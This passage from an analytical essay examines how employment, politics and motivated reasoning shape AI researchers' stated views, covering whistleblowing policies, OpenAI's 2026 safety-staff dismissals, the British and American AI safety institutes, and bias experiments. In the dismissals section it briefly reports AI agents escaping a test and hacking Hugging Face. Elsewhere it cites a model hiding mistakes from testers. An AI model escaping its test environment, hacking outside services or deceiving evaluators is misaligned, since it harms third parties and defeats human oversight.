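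Companies also have their own whistleblowing policies, though few have published them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (November 2025) found a public policy at OpenAI, which promised confidentiality and no retaliation, but none at Google DeepMind. Anthropic later published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models. AIWI, a Berlin group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, considered OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier lab's, and noted that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published theirs. AIWI disclosed that it had discussed an assessment of the policy with OpenAI's leaders. The Information reported that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter when it asked companies to publish their policies.

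A published policy may not reassure someone who stands to lose a lot of money. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI could dismiss most of its staff at any time, who would then lose future payouts. Reports under the policy also went through the company's legal team, which would have to defend OpenAI if a report led to a lawsuit. OpenAI has since revised the policy, but employees can't learn from any policy how the company will treat the next person who uses it.

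### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in July in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

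All three employees had recently written about AI risk on X. Balesni wrote that the chance of AI killing everyone was above 10%. In a post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), Korbak wrote of being "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed Korbak about three weeks after the post.

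The researchers published their account on October 8 as a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that they followed the company's working norms as they then stood, and that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". They each described the reason OpenAI had given them:

- **Korbak** was told that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, without details and with nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job.
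- **Balesni** was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. His work included seeking agreement between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning readable by people, and he said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- **Wang** was told that it was because she had opened an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had clicked on a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

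They also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article about OpenAI's difficulty monitoring its Astra models. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

OpenAI rejected this. It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026), and praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader had told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping independent auditors inside OpenAI. But the company gave no public details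 of the violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

In a similar, earlier dispute, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for alleged leaks, as Woo and Palazzolo reported. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a document about safety preparations with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal practice at the company. He also said that a memo he had sent the board about poor security had contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denied.

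The 2026 dismissals are weak evidence that OpenAI punishes people for holding alarming views. Its staff had been expressing such views in public for weeks, and by the researchers' own count 394 of them had signed the July petition on slowing AI development. Contact with outsiders seems to have been more likely to get employees dismissed than a high estimate of AI risk. Curi may be right that the dismissals showed OpenAI would tolerate only so much dissent, but the company's stated charge concerned information.

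Both sides could also be partly right. An employer can find a real violation and be less forgiving because the person has been a nuisance. The best test would be how OpenAI treated similar mistakes by people who hadn't criticized it, but only the company has those records. In a lawsuit under SB 53, an employee would first have to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Conversations with METR would probably not count as protected reports, since METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI.

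Safety researchers who work with outside evaluators handle sensitive information every day. If they can't tell why three colleagues were fired, the sensible response is to share less than the rules allow, whichever side is right about the firings. They might also post less, although OpenAI says posting was never the problem.

### What silence can show

Suppose 100 people leave each of two labs, and 30 from each have a serious criticism of how their lab handles safety. 80% of these critics speak publicly at the lab that lets former staff talk freely, but only 10% do at the lab that threatens to take away their shares for it.

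| | Open lab | Strict lab |
|---|---|---|
| Critics who speak | 24 | 3 |
| Critics who stay silent | 6 | 27 |
| Others, all silent | 70 | 70 |
| Chance that a silent person is a critic | 8% | 28% |

Someone who counted public critics would conclude that the open lab had eight times as many critics as the strict lab, although both have the same number. At the open lab, silence is fairly good evidence that a person is content, because it lowers the chance that they are a critic from 30% to 8%. At the strict lab, it lowers the chance only to 28%, so it is almost no evidence. An outsider has to know a lab's rules to judge what silence there indicates, and OpenAI's agreements kept the rule itself secret.

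The three people who speak at the strict lab are probably the angriest, the richest or those with the most serious evidence, so they aren't a fair sample of its 30 critics either. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign showed that he was sincere, since he expected it to cost him a lot, but it couldn't show how many of his colleagues agreed with him.

Silence also doesn't show which way a person disagrees, because a non-disparagement agreement stops a former employee even from saying that the company exaggerates the danger to attract investors. Some people who seem silent have complained forcefully to a manager, a board member or the attorney general. Comparing companies with other kinds of employer is even harder, because officials at a safety institute have civil service duties instead of such agreements, and a doubter at MIRI may fear disappointing friends more than breaking a contract.

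OpenAI's release of former staff from their non-disparagement agreements in 2024 allows a better comparison, because it changed the rule for people who had already left. Anyone who criticized the company soon afterwards had probably held that view while the agreement was in force. Those who stayed silent may have had no complaint, but many still owned a stake in OpenAI, and some may have wanted to work for another lab.

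## Government AI safety institutes under political direction

Civil-service neutrality, rather than the risk of losing company shares under an exit agreement, limits what staff at government safety institutes can say. Under this principle, officials carry out an elected government's policy whether or not they agree with it.

### What neutrality asks of officials

The British institute's staff are civil servants, so the UK government's *The Civil Service code* is part of their terms of employment. It requires them to serve the government of the day "no matter what your own political beliefs are". They need a minister's authorization for any contact with the media, and they may not disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. When they advise ministers, however, they must base their advice on the evidence and may not ignore facts that ministers would find inconvenient.

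A scientist at the institute who thinks ministers are wrong to drop a line of research can argue against it while they are deciding. Once they have decided, the code forbids her to obstruct the policy by declining to act on it. If she believes an instruction conflicts with the code itself, she can complain to her managers and eventually to the Civil Service Commission, which oversees the code. If the complaint fails and she still can't follow the instruction, she has to resign. A change of research priorities would rarely conflict with the code, so she would usually have to either accept the change or leave.

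Ministers can change what the UK's AI Security Institute studies, but they can't excuse its staff from being truthful about what they find. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 says the civil service code must require honesty and objectivity. According to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, only another act of parliament can change those minimum requirements.

Some officials do speak in public, and in 1968 the Fulton Committee, which reviewed the British civil service, recommended that they do more to explain the business of government. *The requirement for civil servants to "promote" government policy* (Grube, 2015) argues that officials who promote contested policies inevitably come to look partisan. An AI scientist who presents the institute's remit at a conference is in the same position. She would say much the same things whether she thought the remit excellent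 or foolish, so her speech reveals almost nothing about her private view. Her test results are much better evidence about AI than what she says, because the code requires those results to be right.

American federal employees have somewhat more freedom as private citizens. But the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their job. Whistleblower law covers disclosures of lawbreaking and of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, not ordinary disagreement with policy. A January 2025 executive order, like the British code, regulates conduct but not belief. Officials in policy-influencing posts needn't personally support the president or the administration's policies, but they must implement those policies faithfully or face dismissal.

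### The British institute since 2023

Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of its international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025, under a Labour government, Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to Fortune (2025), the government said the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and disinformation. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse of AI, run jointly with the Home Office.

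The change came days after a summit in Paris where the US vice president, JD Vance, called for less AI regulation, and Britain and the United States both declined to sign the closing declaration. The cause was almost certainly political, since there was no new evidence that week that biased AI was harmless.

Much of the work stayed the same. Staff kept testing leading models for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and the research agenda the institute published that spring still included alignment. It also covered how AI might manipulate people, a topic close to disinformation, so some research on social questions may have continued under the label of security. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said at the time that security had been its focus from the start. If so, the new name described most of the existing work better than the old one.

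At least some of the leadership also stayed. Jade Leung, who joined from OpenAI before the renaming, was still chief technology officer in July 2026 and advised the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The institute's interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

One way to check whether the new remit has silenced the institute is to look for published findings that someone powerful would have preferred to keep private. Some appear in the AI companies' own documents. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's description of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from its American counterpart.

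The institute's staff still report some results that are presumably unwelcome to developers because they reveal flaws in the companies' products. But the companies agreed to publish these results, and ministers would expect a security institute to look for vulnerabilities. A harder test of the staff's independence would be a study showing, for example, that AI treats benefit claimants unfairly or that ministers are promoting AI in hospitals too soon. Ministers wouldn't need to suppress such a study, because staff could justify never starting it by citing the 2025 remit.

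### The American institute under three names

The American institute has had more difficulty. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024 it agreed to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and its director, Elizabeth Kelly, called safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation" in NIST's announcement.

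In March 2025, less than two months after President Trump took office, NIST sent the institute's outside partners a new agreement. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’* reported that the list of skills expected of partners no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". The agreement asked partners to prioritize economic competitiveness and reducing "ideological bias", and dropped work on labeling AI-generated content.

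That June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that national security had for too long been a pretext for censorship and regulation. At his confirmation hearing a few months earlier, he had praised NIST's AI work, Fortune reported. BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* described a new emphasis on American leadership, national security and innovation, although the center kept studying risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity. A year later NIST also removed "safety" from the name of the center's consortium, which had about 280 members, according to FedScoop. NIST attributed the change to the group's "newly expanded goals", including the adoption of AI, as quoted by The National (2026).

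Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the center kept testing models, although observers had expected it to switch from safety to speeding AI up. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was doing the same testing and research as it had under Biden.

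On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's report, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials.

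The administration gave security reasons. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* refers to new national security considerations that call for coordinated action across agencies. The order had the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency set up a classified process for measuring models' cyberattack capabilities. The halt also came amid worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. These concerns are a decent reason to keep some details secret, since a report on which attacks a model can carry out may help an attacker.

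Classified work is a stronger reason for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to withhold some findings than to stop publishing altogether. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, pointed out that CAISI's public reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American firms avoid them. In a letter, he supported the classified work but asked the White House to let the center publish what it could (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had also called for a stronger CAISI shortly before the halt.

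At the end of September, Trump ordered executive agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Reporting to the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department made it useful to have the center's leaders closer to where the government makes AI decisions. As early as April, Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the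 center.

In November the Associated Press (AP) reported that officials at the US center for AI safety had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The AP's sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from repercussions. The center still wasn't publishing its research and had no permanent director. Its annual allocation is $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

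Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize the center's findings or soften them to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would be in charge. She had already helped write the federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. It proposes a clearinghouse that would assign accredited private auditors to AI companies, so the companies couldn't choose their own. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) objects that the administration has gutted agencies and is too open to outside interests for the public to trust its oversight of AI.

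Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Their argument has some merit, because independence had brought the center little of either. Its staff apparently tested Anthropic's models a few days before the government restricted the models in June, but Transformer found that the results hardly affected the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

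Neither the Associated Press nor Reuters reported that anyone had altered a finding. But as long as the center publishes nothing, outsiders could not tell if someone did.

### New priorities, same staff

These changes happened so fast that they help narrow down why employees sound like their employers. An institute has nearly the same staff the day before a renaming and the day after, so selection can't explain the new position. Socialization can't explain it either, because colleagues and daily work influence people over months or years. The remaining explanation is the expression gap, or simply that an institute's website has always presented the position of ministers rather than the beliefs of staff.

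The order about "Super Intelligence" is the clearest example. It defines the new term by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so it changed only the wording. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that officials mostly complied, though half of the 12 projects in one Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their names. Anyone who searched federal documents for mentions of superintelligence would find a huge rise in autumn 2026 and might conclude that American officials had become convinced it was near.

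California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded by ordering state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Officials in Sacramento and Washington could therefore hold identical views about AI and still use different words for it in their reports, because each would use their employer's term.

Most changes are harder to attribute to political direction than the British renaming, because new evidence can also change many people's minds in a week. The renaming followed a summit, not a discovery, so evidence is a poor explanation for it. The American halt on publishing came after Mythos had shown a leap in hacking ability. Some of the center's scientists may have come to think that they should publish less, in which case their private views shifted in the same direction as the order. Finding out would require asking them, and the rules on official information make them unlikely to answer.

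A change in research priorities doesn't necessarily mean a change in belief. A scientist can move from studying bias to studying cyberattacks and still think bias matters more.

Paul Christiano is probably the best-known person whose views the new language doesn't seem to describe. In 2023, before joining the government, he publicly put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. In July 2026, after "safety" had disappeared from the partner agreements and the center's name, Transformer still listed him as the center's head of AI safety. He may have changed his mind in those three years, but it would be a strange coincidence if he had stopped worrying in the same months that the Commerce Department changed its vocabulary.

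### Departures and new hires

Selection begins to matter later, as people leave and others replace them. In a hypothetical institute with 100 staff, 60 think research on bias is important. A minister drops the subject, and the institute's website changes within days, but those 60 people still think the subject is important. Over the next year, 15 of them leave, along with five of the others, and the institute hires 40 people who have read the new remit, ten of whom think research on bias is important. That makes 55 people out of 120, or 46%. The staff as a whole have moved toward a position the minister had already set, without anyone changing their mind.

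The known departures from the American center are all at the top. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director for four days in April 2026. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realizing where the new director had worked before. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". So the White House was apparently screening for an employer, not for an opinion about extinction. Screening by employer could still have a similar effect on opinion. If people from Anthropic are more worried than most, as Coxon's account suggests, a government that avoids hiring them will end up with a less worried staff, even if it never asks candidates about their views.

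The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). He resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. A Commerce Department official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and Axios didn't report a dispute (*Scoop*, 2026). Fall had publicly praised "independent, rigorous measurement science" in May, and the halt on publishing came in the middle of his tenure, but neither fact shows that he resigned in protest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes an agency left without permanent leadership at a delicate moment, but that doesn't explain why Fall left.

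Departures among the scientists would be better evidence, because scientists do the testing and are harder to replace. If those who had worked on the abandoned subjects left at a higher rate than their colleagues in the year after each change, attrition would probably explain the convergence. If they stayed and began to defend the new priorities to friends as well as to the public, they were probably persuaded, or persuaded themselves. The Associated Press mentions departures from the center but doesn't say how many there were or which scientists left.

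## Motivated reasoning: money, career and identity

Officials who talk themselves into agreeing with a new policy are using motivated reasoning. A lab researcher who owns valuable shares could reason the same way, and so could a campaigner whose friends all expect AI to end the world.

### Wanting a particular answer

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes two goals that people can have when they think about a question: an accuracy goal, which is to reach the right answer, and a directional goal, which is to reach a particular answer. People with a directional goal still try to be rational and look for a justification that would convince a neutral observer. But they search their memories for facts that support the answer they want, and don't realize that they would have recalled different facts if they had wanted a different answer. For example, someone who wants to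 believe that she will do well academically may remember more of her past successes than her failures.

In Kunda's account, people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", so someone who can't find a decent justification has to accept the unwelcome answer. A lab researcher could hardly convince himself that a model had passed a test it failed, but he might decide that the test was unrealistic.

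Motivated reasoning differs from lying in that the person believes the conclusion. A researcher who thinks the risk of disaster is 10% but tells a reporter 4% is lying, which widens the expression gap. A researcher whose evidence justifies 4%, and who says so, has updated honestly. A motivated reasoner has evidence that justifies 10% but sincerely believes 4%. Offering her money for an accurate answer might not help, since she thinks she is already giving one.

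Critics in the 1970s objected that psychologists could explain all the evidence for motivated reasoning without mentioning motives. People might draw flattering conclusions just because they fit what they already believed. The same objection applies to AI researchers. A MIRI researcher who has spent ten years finding alignment difficult has good reason to doubt a report that it is easy, whether or not she wants it to be hard.

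### Six facts about AI

Suppose a researcher starts at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then learns six facts. Three of them, such as a model hiding its mistakes from testers, should each double the odds of disaster. The other three, such as a new method that catches most of these deceptions, should each halve the odds. If she weighs them all fairly, they cancel out and she stays at 10%:

> 1/9 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/9

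Now suppose she works at a lab, finds the alarming facts unwelcome and gives each of them half its proper weight. In log odds, half of a doubling means multiplying by the square root of two, or about 1.41:

> 1/9 × 1.41 × 1.41 × 1.41 × ½ × ½ × ½ ≈ 0.039

She ends up just below 4%. A campaigner who made the same mistake with the reassuring facts would end up at 24%. After another six facts, again evenly divided, the gap between them would be wider.

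| How the person weighs the facts | After 6 facts | After 12 facts |
|---|---|---|
| All at full weight | 10% | 10% |
| Alarming facts at half weight | 4% | 1% |
| Reassuring facts at half weight | 24% | 47% |

Both could truthfully say they had considered everything. Scepticism alone wouldn't have caused the problem, because someone who gave all the facts half weight would also have stayed at 10%. Strong enough evidence still changes a biased reader's estimate. If all six facts had been alarming, the lab researcher's estimate would have risen to 47%, although a fair reader's would have reached 88%.

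### Mock lawsuits

Lawyers tend to overestimate their own side's chances in real cases, but they also choose which side to work for. Researchers have to assign sides at random to separate the effect of having a side from the effect of choosing one.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) used a mock lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Participants played the plaintiff or the defendant and tried to agree on a settlement. They also guessed how much a judge who had read the same case papers had awarded, and said what they considered fair. Some learned their role before reading the papers and others afterwards.

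Participants who knew their role while reading disagreed more with their opponents and were less likely to settle. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reviews such experiments and reports a large effect on disagreement, about one standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary). Participants who learned their role after reading had the same incentive to win, so the bias must have come largely from how people read the evidence. If AI researchers are similar, working at a lab should distort their views less if they studied the arguments about AI risk beforehand than if they first encountered those arguments at work.

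Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found an effect on disagreement in the same direction but only about half as large. One of their statistical analyses, which combined the new data with the old, favored the hypothesis that knowing one's role had no effect on settlement. They still considered the replication successful.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same lawsuit to test a remedy on 98 business students. Before negotiating, half of them had to list the weaknesses in their own case. In the other half, plaintiffs expected the judge to award $21,783 more than defendants did, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Among students who had listed weaknesses, the gap was $4,676, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 4% of pairs failed to settle.

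In the team's earlier work, telling participants about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. AI researchers who have read a lot about bias, as many people around MIRI have, may therefore still be prone to it. It might help more for Anthropic staff to write down the best reasons for the company to stop, and for MIRI staff to write down the best reasons to expect alignment to go well.

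### Experts who think they know who hired them

Business students in a half-hour negotiation are not much like professional scientists. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. The researchers offered experienced practitioners a two-day workshop on tests that estimate how dangerous an offender is. In return, the practitioners agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of cases. Weeks later, each practitioner met a lawyer and scored the same four files, some believing the prosecution had hired them and others believing the defense had.

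Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution expert would have scored the offender higher than about 80% of the defense experts did. Murrie stressed that most people in the field try to be objective and that not every expert showed the bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

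The bias was larger on the test with less standardized scoring. AI researchers have no standardized method for estimating the probability of human extinction, so they probably have even more room to be biased without noticing.

Outside the laboratory, experts also choose their clients. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take death penalty cases for the defense but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for either side. None would work only for the prosecution. A defense lawyer may therefore hire an expert who already sympathizes with the client, and the expert may then lean further that way during the case. Selection and motivated reasoning could easily combine in the same way at AI organizations.

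Other studies of experts have found smaller effects. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, told each of 159 psychologists and psychology students that the defense, the alleged victim's side or the court had hired them to assess an accusation of child abuse. Their ratings of its credibility didn't differ significantly by who had hired them, though the study was smaller than planned and could have missed a modest effect. But those working for the defense emphasized evidence that undermined the accusation more than those working for the alleged victim's side did. Two AI researchers might similarly agree on a risk of 15% but emphasize different evidence, such as failed or successful safety tests.

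Otzipka and Volbert also asked half the participants to compare the competing explanations in a structured table, but this didn't significantly reduce the bias. They describe an earlier experiment in which letters from the opposing sides produced no bias. So the bias and the remedies for it are both less dependable than the mock lawsuits suggest.

### Students and debaters

Being assigned a side may bias people's judgment even without a financial incentive. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had 391 law students act out a Supreme Court argument in class, with roles assigned essentially at random. Afterwards, the students predicted anonymously who would win. More than half of those who argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who argued against it. Students who played judges were in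 between. Most students had known their role for 40 minutes or less, and a reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference.

Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" because such biases can last after a role ends, when people no longer have any motive to favor their side. The bias may instead come from having spent more time on one side's arguments. If so, taking away a lab employee's shares wouldn't remove a bias that came from preparing the lab's case, and a communications officer at MIRI would be just as prone to this bias. But years in a role may not make the bias much worse. In Spamann's study it was greater among students who had known their role for under an hour than among those who had known for five days, although the two groups were in different classes and had read different materials.

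Schwardmann and colleagues studied 473 competitors at four international debating tournaments. Organizers assigned debaters a side at random and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. The researchers then asked them how likely it was that certain relevant claims were true, such as that more than 35% of British respondents to a survey had seen more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free travel area. On average, debaters rated claims that helped their own side 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win the same debate in other rooms.

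An hour of hearing the opposing arguments hardly changed these gaps, and the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% of its original size the next day. Debaters earned more for accurate answers, but raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect on the bias, which suggests they weren't just saying what suited them.

The bias was weaker when debaters divided real money between charities, with no significant difference before the debate and only a small one afterwards. Experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about facts as the others, but they were just as overconfident in their side. The average effect across all three measures was about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory studies.

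An effect of this size couldn't explain the difference between MIRI and other employers in Bensinger's survey. A gap of 7 points near 50% makes one side's odds about 1.3 times the other's. MIRI's mean of 80% implies odds about ten times those implied by the 28% at other employers. But a forecast of catastrophe usually depends on several judgments, and a small bias in each can compound. If five things must all go wrong, someone who gives each a 58% chance arrives at 6.6%, while someone who gives each a 51% chance arrives at 3.5%.

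### What an employee's shares depend on

The sums at frontier labs are far larger than any prize in these experiments. Curi reported that competition for staff has raised pay packages for the most sought-after researchers to hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of a lab employee's pay can come as shares that vest over several years, so someone who resigns before they vest may give up a fortune.

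Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports that critics think the listing will test the company's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success. The listing also gives employees a daily price for their shares, even if they can't sell yet. Before the listing, Anthropic was considering an unusually long lockup, a period in which existing shareholders may not sell (The Information, relayed in Newsquawk's *Anthropic considers letting shareholders sell in IPO, reports The Information*).

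Many employees had already passed up a chance to sell. When Anthropic arranged for investors to buy staff shares at a company valuation of $350 billion, the investors had as much as $6 billion available but couldn't find enough sellers, according to SightsIn Plus. Keeping the shares suggests confidence in the business, but it is weak evidence of what employees believe about extinction. An employee who thought AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone might still expect the shares to do very well if it didn't.

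The most important question is which beliefs employees have a financial incentive to hold. An employee might have $3 million in vested shares and another $2 million that she will lose if she leaves. Raising her estimate of the chance of extinction from 5% to 20% doesn't by itself lose her any money. But if she decides that it is wrong to work there, she has to give up the $2 million or live with a bad conscience. If the public comes to agree that the company should stop, she may lose the other $3 million too.

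Money should therefore distort her estimate of the danger less than it distorts her views on whether her employer should continue and whether it is more responsible than its rivals. This would fit Coxon's description of Anthropic's staff as aware of the risks but sure that the most responsible lab should get there first. That belief is very convenient for a shareholder, though it could also be correct.

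### Pledges to give the money away

Some employees pledge to give much of their equity to charity, which makes it less plausible that they want the money for themselves. But a pledge rarely removes the incentive. A person with $20 million who gives away 80% still has $4 million, enough to change most people's lives.

Generosity can also give her a new reason to want the share price to rise. If she believes that a good charity saves a life for every $5,000, her $16 million donation would save 3,200 people. Leaving the company early, or campaigning for it to stop, might then seem like letting some of them die. Someone who would be ashamed to stay for a bigger house might not be ashamed to stay so that she can give more to charity.

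Pledges could also spread the incentive beyond the labs. A nonprofit that expected large gifts of Anthropic shares would have a financial interest in the company's success, much as MIRI now has an interest in keeping donors who want a halt. Neither organization would need instructions, since its managers would know that next year's salaries depended on donations.

### Career and self-image

Employees without many shares still have careers to protect. Researchers who spend five years at a lab gain skills, contacts and a reputation that other labs value most. If they come to believe that nobody should build frontier AI, they may have to start again somewhere that values their experience less. A well-known pessimist who changed his mind would likewise disappoint the people who read his books and invite him to speak.

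An employer may also reward sincere belief without meaning to. In the tournaments, debaters whose opinions happened to fit their assigned side scored higher. If the same is true of people who represent AI organizations in public, those who believe their organization's position will do the job better, and someone who wants to be good at the job has a reason to come to believe it.

Most people also want to think that their work does some good. The question is uncomfortable for lab employees who believe they may be helping to cause a catastrophe, and for campaigners who may be delaying a cure for cancer. A smoker with a similar conflict can quit or find reasons to doubt that cigarettes are harmful. An AI researcher can also believe that the danger is real but that their presence reduces it.

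Higher pay doesn't necessarily strengthen this motive. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people to tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, people who received $1 later rated the task 1.8 points more interesting than people who received nothing, while those who received $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was enough to justify lying, while people who had lied for $1 felt better if they came to believe what they had said. The groups were small, and nobody has shown that the result applies to people who work on AI. If it does, a modestly paid nonprofit employee may have a greater need to believe in the mission than an engineer who can tell himself he is there for the money.

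### Alarm from people who own shares

Many lab employees say alarming things about their own industry, which is the obvious objection to explaining their views by motivated reasoning. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of DeepMind have both done so, and Coxon gave up shares to leave Anthropic. Curi describes highly paid researchers who have repeatedly clashed with their companies' strategies.

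These cases rule out a simple version of the theory, in which owning shares makes people think AI is safe. They are weaker evidence against the version in which owning shares makes people think their company should carry on. But even that version does not easily explain why Hubinger admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, since the admission could persuade others that the company should stop.

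Warnings about AI may also hurt the labs less than they seem to. A warning that a product could overpower humanity implies that the product is extremely capable, which may appeal to some investors. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reported that within two weeks in June 2026, both companies published warnings about the pace of AI, released their most powerful models so far and filed confidentially to go public. The companies clearly didn't expect the warnings to ruin their listings. It is harder to tell whether the warnings helped, since the new models would have attracted investors anyway.

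The experiments show that randomly assigning people a side can change what they sincerely believe, but they can't show how much of any AI researcher's view comes from this effect. The surveys of AI researchers compared people by employer, sector or role, not by how much they stood to lose. A better survey would ask researchers how large their unvested stake is, how likely they think extinction is, and whether they think their employer should stop. Vesting dates could also help, because they change the stake on a day fixed in advance. If money distorts judgment this way, people with more to lose should be more likely to say their employer should continue, even if their estimates of extinction risk are no lower than anyone else's.

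## When strategy follows the staff, or both follow the evidence

Staff can agree with their employer's strategy even if the employer didn't change their minds. They may have pushed the employer to adopt it, or staff and leaders may have separately reached the same conclusion from the same test results.

### Why scarce researchers have bargaining power

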